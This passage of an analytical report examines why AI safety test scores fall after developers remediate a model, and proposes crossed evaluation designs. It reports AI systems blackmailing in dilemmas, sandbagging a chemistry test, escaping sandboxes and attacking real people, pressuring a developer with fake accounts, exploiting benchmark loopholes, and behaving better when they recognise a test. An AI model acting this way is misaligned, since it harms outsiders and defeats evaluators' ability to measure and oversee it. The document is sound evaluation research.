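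They first generated similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%. When the model also explained its ethical reasons in the training transcripts, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. However, training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of fix risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer.

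They then tried training the model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, so the model never has to act. Three million tokens of this material worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. But being unlike the test was not enough, because the result also depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the principles Anthropic has published for it. Without that step, the rate on the test was 19%.

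Anthropic used the test-like dilemmas to train two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, a later model that had received the broader training. Lindsey (2026) says more generally, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training (training a model to behave as its developer intends) often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

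Still, tuning a model on tests does not always produce a narrow fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents use scores on public benchmarks to develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked in long conversational audits and on a held-out test, meaning one whose items and close variants were not used to fix the system. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may be why their fixes were less narrow than those from training on a single kind of dilemma.

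Broader training doesn't always carry over either. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, and found that the benefit of such documents survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar technique. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, documents about good and bad AIs led to similar results. How widely a fix will apply seems hard to predict from the training material.

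A fix can also replace one fault with another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which a second model, the reward model, scores a language model's answers. Reward models tend to favor long answers, so developers may subtract points for length. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length in training a small model, its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the length penalty caused neither the overconfidence nor the loss of accuracy.

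They also proved that developers cannot detect such a substitution by checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, even if they know the true quality of every answer. Developers have to examine what the language model produces after training and measure several traits at once. None of the 30 published fixes that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to establish that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) argues, mainly from a theoretical model, that penalizing the misbehavior a monitor catches can favor misbehavior that the monitor misses.

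Most of these results concern propensity. A model that has stopped blackmailing engineers can presumably still write a threatening email. The loss of accuracy on open-ended questions is closer to a capability result, but the unchanged multiple-choice score suggests the model had not simply lost knowledge. Expecting a fix for a hacking test to be equally narrow is an extrapolation, and it is most reasonable for refusal training, which changes propensity even when a capability test prompted it.

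Testing with new tasks can reveal a fix that works only on the original ones. Suppose that in the invented hacking case, the July service completes 4 of the 50 original tasks but 27 of 50 new ones, while the March snapshot completes about as many in one set as in the other. Then the developer has taught the model to refuse requests that resemble the March tasks, and most of the hazard remains.

### Models that recognize a test

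Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It distorts a result only if the model then acts differently than it would in ordinary use. The model might behave better on a propensity test, or deliberately do worse on a capability test (which researchers call sandbagging).

Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note to the effect that a high score would lead to its deletion. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately submitted answers that would fail. Because the testers had given it a motive, the case shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

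Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested either by counting how often it raises the possibility unprompted or by asking it to tell tests from real use. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason first, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at recognizing the sabotage tests. O'Brien reports the same pattern for Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

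In some settings, models may now suspect a test nearly all the time. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Plotting this figure against the earlier ones as a trend would be a mistake, because the tests and counting methods differ.

None of these rates measures how much awareness changes a score, because a model can recognize a test and still behave as it would have anyway. To measure the effect, researchers have to change the model's awareness and keep the rest of the test the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that did this with two Anthropic models and a task that invited cheating. Adding a line to the prompt that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent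 behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the result tentative. If it holds up, two teams testing the same snapshot could get cheating rates that differ by a factor of five because one of them mentioned the benchmark. Hobbhahn (2025) reported an effect in the same direction in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research. Removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased its covert misbehavior, and adding awareness reduced it.

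But awareness of being tested does not always improve behavior. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. A stronger belief that nothing is real could therefore raise the rate of misbehavior in a later test. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

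A model's awareness that it is being tested can increase between two tests just because the second model is newer, but remediation can probably increase it too. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker recalls that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests and attributes this to the model's recognizing them. Kutasov and colleagues credit the model's near-zero blackmail rate to training on test-like dilemmas. Both explanations could be right, since training on thousands of artificial dilemmas may well teach a model to recognize them.

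The cause of the model's suspicion also matters. Souly and colleagues built a test environment that closely imitated a real coding tool. When they ran ordinary coding jobs in it, the best model could distinguish the results from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios still looked like tests, apparently because of what they asked the model to do. Souly and colleagues argue that this kind of suspicion undermines a result less if the same tasks come up in real use, because the model would be suspicious there too. By the same argument, a model that assumes every request to attack a hospital is a test might also hold back when a real criminal asks. Its low score would then fairly indicate how much help that criminal could get, but not what the model is capable of.

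Most of this evidence again concerns propensity, but a model can also withhold knowledge on a capability test, even if it doesn't suspect that it is being tested. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, it got 48.1% right, about the same as guessing. So even a multiple-choice score can depend on willingness as well as knowledge. They then adjusted a single feature (a pattern of activity inside the network) connected with refusal, and accuracy rose to 93%. The work is preliminary, but it is good evidence that the model still had the knowledge.

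Testers can look for this problem by changing the cues that suggest a test, or the model's stated purpose, while keeping the task the same. If the score changes, it depends on more than capability. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps, but perhaps less than it used to, since Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to the internals of such models. Goel and colleagues also used this kind of access.

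### Weaker elicitation the second time

A second team may fail to draw out a capability that the first team found. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a model has probability p of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of completing the task at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the model has an 8.8% chance of completing each of the 50 hacking tasks on a single attempt. The March team allows ten attempts per task and counts the task as completed if any attempt succeeds. The chance of completing a task is then 1 − 0.912^10, or 60%, so the team should expect 30 completed tasks. If the July team allows only one attempt, it should expect about 4. These are the March and July scores from the invented case, but here nobody has changed the model.

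Real tasks vary in difficulty, which usually makes the drop smaller. If the model succeeds in nine of every ten attempts on 24 of the tasks, and in one of every 40 attempts on the other 26, it still completes about 30 tasks when given ten attempts at each, but about 22 when given one. A reader therefore needs to know how often the model succeeded on each task as well as how many attempts it had.

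The teams may also give the model different tools. UK AISI used to let agents use the internet in its cyber tests, as a real attacker could. After the Mythos 5 incident, it paused its highest-risk tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. A model that needs to look things up may now score lower than it would have before the incident. These changes reduced a hazard created by UK AISI's own testing, but they did not make the models less capable.

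A score can also fall because the later testers had less time or access. O'Brien writes that outside evaluators lack the time and model access to test frontier models rigorously. If the developer tests a model first with full access, and an outside team later tests it through the public service, the second score will tend to be lower for that reason alone. The two results need not conflict, because each score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

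Better elicitation has the opposite effect and can hide a remediation that worked. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tasks rose from 5% to 71% when a later team gave it better tools. Suppose that, between those two tests, OpenAI had made a change that halved the model's success rate. The later team would have measured about 35%, a sevenfold increase, even though the change prevented half of the successful attacks. Readers might have concluded that the fix had failed or even made the model more dangerous.

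The July team can test whether elicitation explains a fall by applying its own procedure to the March snapshot. If the snapshot also completes about 4 tasks, either the July procedure elicits less capability than the March one did or the July tasks are harder. The team can also plot the score against the number of attempts or the time allowed. A curve still rising at the end of the test suggests that the team stopped before reaching the model's limit.

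### Changes to the test

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an unearned pass. In one common kind, the model has to repair software whose stored history already contains the official repair, and it copies that repair. If the benchmark's maintainers then delete the history, the model has to do the work itself, and its score may fall even though the model is the same.

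Luo and colleagues followed three such repairs. In one task, three models had to reconstruct the technical description of an industrial robot, and all three had passed by downloading a description from the internet. The researchers blocked network access and gave each model three new attempts. Only one of the nine succeeded. Someone who compared the results without knowing about the repair would think the models had become much worse at the task.

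In a software task, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the answer from the project's history. After the researchers removed access to that history, the same model solved the task honestly. So an unearned pass does not prove that the model lacks the ability, and closing a loophole will not always lower the score. A repair may also be incomplete. In the third task, the repair blocked the stored history but left a readable copy of a protected test elsewhere, which was found in one of seven new attempts. A score can therefore fall again when someone completes the repair.

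A model's tendency to use loopholes also affects its score. Luo and colleagues used AI judges to check 3,810 passing runs for evidence that the model had knowingly exploited the test. On one software benchmark, Fable 5 passed 49 matched tasks, and they found such violations in 36 of them. Fable 5.1 passed only 36 of the same 49 tasks, with violations in 4 of those passes.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
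|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 49 | 36 |
| Tasks passed with a confirmed violation | 36 | 4 |
| Tasks passed without one | 13 | 32 |

Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5 but passed more than twice as many without a violation. Of the 13 passes that disappeared, 12 had involved violations by Fable 5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.1 because it included only tasks that Fable 5 had passed, so the newer model could not score higher. Luo and colleagues also warn that the models may have had different access to the stored history and the internet, so better behavior may not fully explain the difference. But the case shows how a capability score can fall because a model cheats less, even while its honest performance improves.

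Testers sometimes break a test by accident. UK AISI once misconfigured a cyber capability test and made it impossible to solve. A failure on such a test is no evidence either way about the model's ability, and a later score may rise simply because someone fixed the mistake.

A score can also fall because the scoring rule changed. In the sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, an AI evaluator could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different approach, so a single test might have several branches. They recorded whether a behavior occurred on any branch, whether it occurred on the last branch, and how often it occurred across all branches. If a model misbehaves on only the first of four branches, it counts as misbehaving under the first rule but not the second, and it scores 25% under the third. A team that switched from the first rule to the second between tests could report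 an improvement even if the transcripts were identical.

Testers can measure how much a change to the test affects a model's score by running one snapshot of the model on both versions. If the snapshot is no longer available, they can reread the transcripts of earlier passes that are missing from the later results and check whether the model passed legitimately.

### Dividing a fall between several causes

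Several of these causes can operate between the same two tests, and it may be impossible to assign each a fixed share of the fall. Suppose that 6 of the 30 tasks completed in March relied on leaked answers. The testers close the leak before July, which leaves 24. The July team allows fewer attempts, which halves that number to 12. The developer's refusal training then cuts it by two-thirds, to 4.

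In this order, remediation removed 8 tasks. But if the developer had run the new model on the original March test, with the leak still in it, refusal training would have cut the score from 30 to 10, a loss of 20 tasks. Both figures are correct. The first is the effect of remediation on the July test, and the second is its effect on the March test. They differ because the effects of the causes multiply instead of adding. A developer who reports how much a fix lowered the score therefore also has to state which version of the test produced the figure.

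The March result overstated the model's honest performance by 6 tasks. The other 20 tasks of the drop in the score came from fewer attempts and refusal training, so they are not evidence against the March result.

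## Documented sequences of test, change and retest

Outsiders can rarely divide up a real fall in this way, because companies seldom publish exactly what they changed between two tests. Five public sequences come closest. For each one, it helps to ask what the earlier test found, what the developer did, what the later test found, whether both tests used the same snapshot, tasks and scoring, and whether any source documents that the earlier result caused the change.

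### Claude models in weakened sandboxes

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cyber tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs at UK AISI, where the internet access was deliberate. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

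Anthropic then changed its testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This makes the tests safer, but it could also lower later scores, because a model may never complete an escape while the classifier is running, however inclined it is to try.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic built to study this behavior directly. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something helpful outside it, such as a file or a password. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, that Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that the prompts may stress urgency but never authorize the model to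 leave. The models ran without the safeguards of the finished products.

Siren measures how often a model reaches outside or tries to, how often it uses what it finds there, and how often it does so without reasonable authorization. The strictest count, misaligned use, fell from 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the figures Anthropic gave when it released Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. These figures are probably Siren's second count, since they lie between the other two.

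However, Faisal (2026) also reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the newest models still reached outside their sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. A reader could therefore describe the same model as leaving its sandbox quite often or as hardly ever misbehaving, depending on which count they use.

The fall is far too large to be chance, but according to 杨, Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models did better. Its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or greater awareness of being tested.

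cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticizes the Mythos 5.2 system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model) for leaving this question open. In Anthropic's behavioral audits, awareness of being tested seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the company gave little indication of how the models' behavior changed as a result.

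Awareness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness percentages in the audits, yet Mythos 5.1's rate of misaligned use in Siren was at least about eight times as high. The audits used different scenarios from Siren, though, so a model's awareness in one may not predict its awareness in the other well.

These results measure propensity, but the related capability was growing over the same period. According to Pogorelec, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities. The model had probably become better at getting out of a sandbox, even though the figure fell from 39% to 3.1%.

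In Siren, O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested three changes that did not alter the model: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a tool for reporting flaws, and using an "auto mode" that checks each action before it runs. With all three in place, Mythos 5's rate of misaligned use fell from 25.8% to 0.1%, and the rates of five other models fell to zero. A team that used Mythos 5 only inside a product with these protections might find the 25.8% figure hard to explain, even though the model had not been retrained.

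It is less clear which version of Mythos 5.2 each team tested. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, recorded its observations of the model's research abilities on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. In a later report, METR calls the snapshot it used "Model 3 Early", which suggests that a later one existed. Some results reported for Mythos 5.2 may therefore describe a different version from the one customers received.

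### OpenAI's shelved Astra model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. These findings concern propensity. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

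OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 is a documented response to a test result. But the public record does not appear to show which of the tests OpenAI repeated on GPT-6.2, how the two models scored, or whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of GPT-6.1 or a separately trained model. Outsiders can't find out by testing GPT-6.1 themselves, because OpenAI never released it.

Selection also makes this kind of comparison hard to interpret. Suppose two models misbehave equally often, with true levels exactly at a company's limit of 50 points, and the noise in a single test has a standard deviation of 5. Scores above the limit will average about 54, and scores below it about 46. If the company shelves a model that scores above the limit and then releases one that scores below it, the released model will look about 8 points better on average, even though it is no safer. The usual regression to the mean affects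 only the earlier score, but here selection biases both scores in opposite directions, because the first model had to fail and the second had to pass.

More information is available about GPT-6 Astra, which came out shortly before. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on it and added new automated attacks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope.

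OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify which alignment tests the company had built after training. It also explained how its honeypot test, which tempts a model to misbehave, related to the training and to an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Both details help a reader judge whether a good score reflects a narrow fix. The revised card adds that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

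### Biological risk since 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It had designed these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons such as a pandemic virus. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic called the step precautionary. Its tests had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous, but the results were too high to rule out the danger. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had stayed below even the most conservative thresholds.

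Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, although they found the evidence limited. Models already had close to perfect scores on most of the public biology benchmarks, and the tests hardly covered the physical work of making a weapon. They considered a high score ambiguous and a poor score good evidence that a model adds little risk, though a poor score is good evidence only if the model is trying to answer.

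This is the best-documented case of a capability test leading to new safeguards, and measured capability did not fall afterwards. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rated the model able to help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with novel ones. Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models.

In November, the Mythos 5.2 system card reported a higher result, in an account quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model on scientific problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so the model might have done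 better with better tools. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the higher threshold but complains that the company has not made clear what result would cross it.

The teams used Mythos, but most customers get Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes these as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, which an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. An outside team that gave Fable 5.2 a set of dangerous biology questions would therefore be partly testing Opus 5, and a low score could seem to contradict the graders' figure of 15 days.

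A change in blocking can also raise the public score. Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, although Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust. Suppose that Fable answers 80% of a set of harmless biology questions correctly, and that Opus 5, which answers the questions the classifiers block, gets 50% right. If the classifiers went from blocking 50 of 100 questions to blocking 30, the score would rise from 65 to 71 even if Fable itself had not improved.

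### Fixes within hours of a report

The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, has long looked for bias in the answers of commercial language models. Its *How Evolving Guardrails & RLHF Is Creating False Confidence In LLM Safety* reports that companies often fix a failure soon after hearing about it, sometimes within minutes or hours. Some of the quickest fixes are filters that exclude a whole category of content until the company can adjust the model.

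Of all these sources, GDELT's account comes closest to describing remediation bias. Users read about a failure, try to reproduce it, can't, and conclude that it was a random one-off. In the worst cases, GDELT agrees not to publish until the company has made its fix. This delay protects people from harm, but anyone who learns of the failure from the publication can't reproduce it in the same form, which makes a correct report look wrong.

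GDELT's evidence that its reports cause the fixes is mostly the timing of the fixes. A model may give a biased answer consistently for days or weeks, then stop within hours of a complaint. If a company changed the relevant behavior about once every two weeks for its own reasons, the chance of a change in any given three-hour period would be only about 1%. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation for one fast fix and a worse one for several. But GDELT highlights the quickest cases on its page and does not count the slow ones.

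The fixes also seem narrow. GDELT could often produce the same bias again by changing a few words of the question. Fixing one problem often undid the fix for another, and routine updates could bring back a whole group of biases at once, sometimes worse than before. GDELT names no models and gives no figures or dates, so nobody can check these claims against a model snapshot. The claims fit research findings on training with test-like examples, but they are a practitioner's testimony rather than a measurement.

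### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

An older case has better measurements, though it did not begin with the finding of a hazard. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The model's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

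Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that readers had confused behavior with capability. The test had used only prime numbers. When they tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, neither version could tell primes from composites, and the update had only changed which answer the model guessed. The programs had failed because the June version put formatting marks around its code that a person would delete, but that stopped the code from running unedited.

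The reply was right about the code but may have overstated its case on the prime numbers. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou mixed primes with composites in a revised version of the study, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, so the March version had apparently been doing more than guessing. They partly attributed the fall to the June version being less responsive to an instruction to reason step by step. A different prompt might therefore have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

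The drop in answers to sensitive questions looks most like the result of a safety fix. But no source establishes that OpenAI made that change in response to an earlier test, and the study was not a check on an earlier finding of danger. The study is good evidence that people mistake changed behavior for lost capability, but it isn't a case of remediation bias.

### How much direct evidence there is

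| | Claude in sandboxes | GPT-6.1 and 6.2 Astra | Claude and biology | GDELT's reports | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Propensity | Propensity | Capability | Propensity | Mostly propensity, widely read as capability |
| Earlier finding | 39% used outside resources | Below company standards; scores unknown | Anthropic could not rule out serious help with weapons | Consistent bias; no figures | 97.6% on primes |
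| Developer's action | Probably boundary training | Shelved 6.1; changes in 6.2 unknown | Added ASL-3 protections | Filters or changes to the model | Updated the model; reasons unknown |
| Later finding | 3.1% | Unknown | Capability still rising | Original failure gone, variants remain | 2.4% on primes |
| Same snapshot? | No, except when testing added protections | No | No | Unknown | No |
| Same test? | Apparently | Unknown | Only in part | Yes, then reworded | Yes |
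| Did the earlier finding cause the change? | Plausible, not documented | Yes for the shelving; unknown for 6.2 | Yes | Inferred from timing | No evidence |

To separate a change in the system from a change in the test, researchers need to run both the old and new versions of the system on both the old and new tests. None of the four recent sequences has public results for all four combinations. In the sandbox case, the missing result is how the newer models behave in UK AISI's original test with live internet access. Nobody is likely to supply it, because that test affected real people.

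Two comparisons from outside those sequences do have all four. One is GPT-4 on prime numbers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) provides the other. It examines the scores of two OpenAI models, o1 and its successor o3, on a test of practical virology. OpenAI had asked the models to pick the single correct answer. The test's creators later asked them to pick every correct answer, which is harder, and used a slightly different set of questions.

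| Models | Test | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March and June 2023 | Prime numbers only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4, March and June 2023 | Prime and composite numbers | 84% | 51% |
| o1 and o3 | Virology, one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| o1 and o3 | Virology, every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

GPT-4 fell 95 points on one test and 33 on the other, and o3's improvement showed only on the harder format. Neither comparison involved a developer acting on a finding of danger between tests, so they show how much the choice of test matters but don't measure remediation.

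Changing the testers can make just as much difference. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, compares scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR got a score of 0.51 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while Anthropic got 0.21 from the same model and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. Someone comparing METR's score for the older model with Anthropic's score for the newer one would conclude that capability had halved, even though the score rose slightly when Anthropic tested both models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

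The individual parts of remediation bias are therefore better documented than the bias as a whole. Siren's results for Mythos 5 are strong evidence that added protections can nearly eliminate a measured behavior in an unchanged model, and the ASL-3 case is strong evidence that developers add safeguards because of capability tests. There is much less evidence that people then dismiss the earlier finding. GDELT asserts that users do, without giving examples, and the reaction to the 2023 study shows a related mistake. None of the five sequences includes a documented case of a named expert, company or regulator rejecting a sound capability result because a remediated system later scored lower.

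## Study designs and reports that keep the comparison valid

A developer that still has both versions of a system can measure what a fix achieved by running each version on the test that led to the fix and on a held-out test that did not inform the fix. Statisticians call this a crossed design because every version is run on every test.

### The crossed design

Suppose each test has 100 hacking tasks and the scores are as follows:

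| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 60 | 55 |
| Changed version | 20 | 45 |
| Fall | 40 | 10 |

The score fell by 40 points on the old test but only 10 on the new one, so 30 of the 40 points are specific to the old test. The developer may have trained the model on examples too similar to the old tasks, or the model may have learned to recognize them. Real attackers will seldom attempt a task from the old test, so the 10-point fall better indicates how much safer the system has become. The fix prevented two-thirds of the successful attacks on the old test but fewer than a fifth on the new one, so a developer that reported only the old result would overstate the improvement.

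The fall on each test measures the effect of the fix on that test only if the fix is the sole difference between the two versions. Developers often improve a model in other ways while fixing it. If the fix lowered the score on the new test by 25 points and better programming skill raised it by 15, the score would fall by only 10. A developer can separate the two effects by saving a copy of the model after applying the fix and before changing anything else.

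Comparing the original version's two scores shows which test is harder. The new test is slightly harder, so easier tasks do not explain the changed version's score of 45. This assumes that the original version had no special advantage on the old test, such as having seen leaked solutions. Luck may also have raised the original score of 60 a little, since that score prompted the developers to act. Testers should therefore rerun the original version alongside the changed one instead of reusing its old score.

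If the developer had deleted the original version before anyone wrote the new test, the other three scores would not be enough to show how much of the fall was specific to the old test. The original could have scored 55 on the new test, or 85. At 85, the fix would have removed 40 points there too, so none of the fall would be specific to the old test.

Subtracting one fall from the other also assumes that a point means the same thing on both tests. Suppose the new test were so hard that the original version scored 9 and the changed version 3. The falls would be 40 and 6, so 34 points would seem specific to the old test. Yet on both tests the changed version completes a third as many tasks as the original, which suggests that the fix carried over fully. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing a new test on which the original version scores near the middle of the range, and they can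 check whether ratios and differences lead to the same conclusion. They do in the main example, where the changed version completes 33% as many tasks as the original on the old test and 82% as many on the new one.

A hundred tasks are too few to measure the smaller fall well. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval around the 30 points runs from about 11 to 49. The interval around the 10-point fall runs from about −4 to 24, so the fix may have achieved nothing on new tasks. With 400 tasks in each test, that interval would narrow to about 3 to 17. Giving both versions the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually narrows it further, because a task that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other.

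These four scores can't show whether the changed version is less capable or only less willing. To find out, testers have to repeat the design with pre-mitigation versions, which makes eight scores in all.

### What testers need to run it

Much of what the design requires has to be in place before the developer makes the fix. That may partly explain why none of the recent public cases has all four scores.

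The most important requirement is a preserved snapshot of the original version. To recreate what the first team tested, the developer has to keep the standing instructions, filters, tools, randomness settings and test software as well as the model's weights. Storage is cheap, but keeping old software working takes staff time. Even a perfect copy may score differently if it relies on live websites that have since changed.

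The main drawback of keeping a snapshot is that somebody could steal or misuse a hazardous system the developer might otherwise have deleted. An old snapshot adds little risk if newer and stronger models are on the same servers, but an unprotected copy of the company's most capable model is a serious liability. Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If evaluators run a hazardous snapshot on the developer's machines instead of taking a copy, there is one less place to steal it from. The developer can also set a date for deleting the snapshot, late enough for reviewers to finish their retests and raise objections.

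Pre-mitigation access carries the same security risk, and the training that removes refusals can damage the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues give an example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. On two such tests, the version of OpenAI's o1 with safeguards outscored the version without them. It is therefore worth testing both versions and using the higher score as the lower bound on capability.

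Both versions also need the same elicitation budget. The simplest way is to reuse the same prompts and tools, but a prompt that works on the original version may fail on the changed one for a trivial reason, and a real attacker would try another. It is fairer to fix the effort, for example at 100 hours of staff time and ten attempts per task, and let the testers adapt their methods to each version. The result then depends partly on the testers' skill, which will improve with practice and make whichever version they test last look more capable, so half the team should start with each version. An equal budget makes the comparison fair, but a more patient attacker may still get further with either version.

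Each task needs several attempts because even agents built on the same model can perform differently. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, gave 106 AI agents the same 20 data-analysis tasks. When two agents built on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs.

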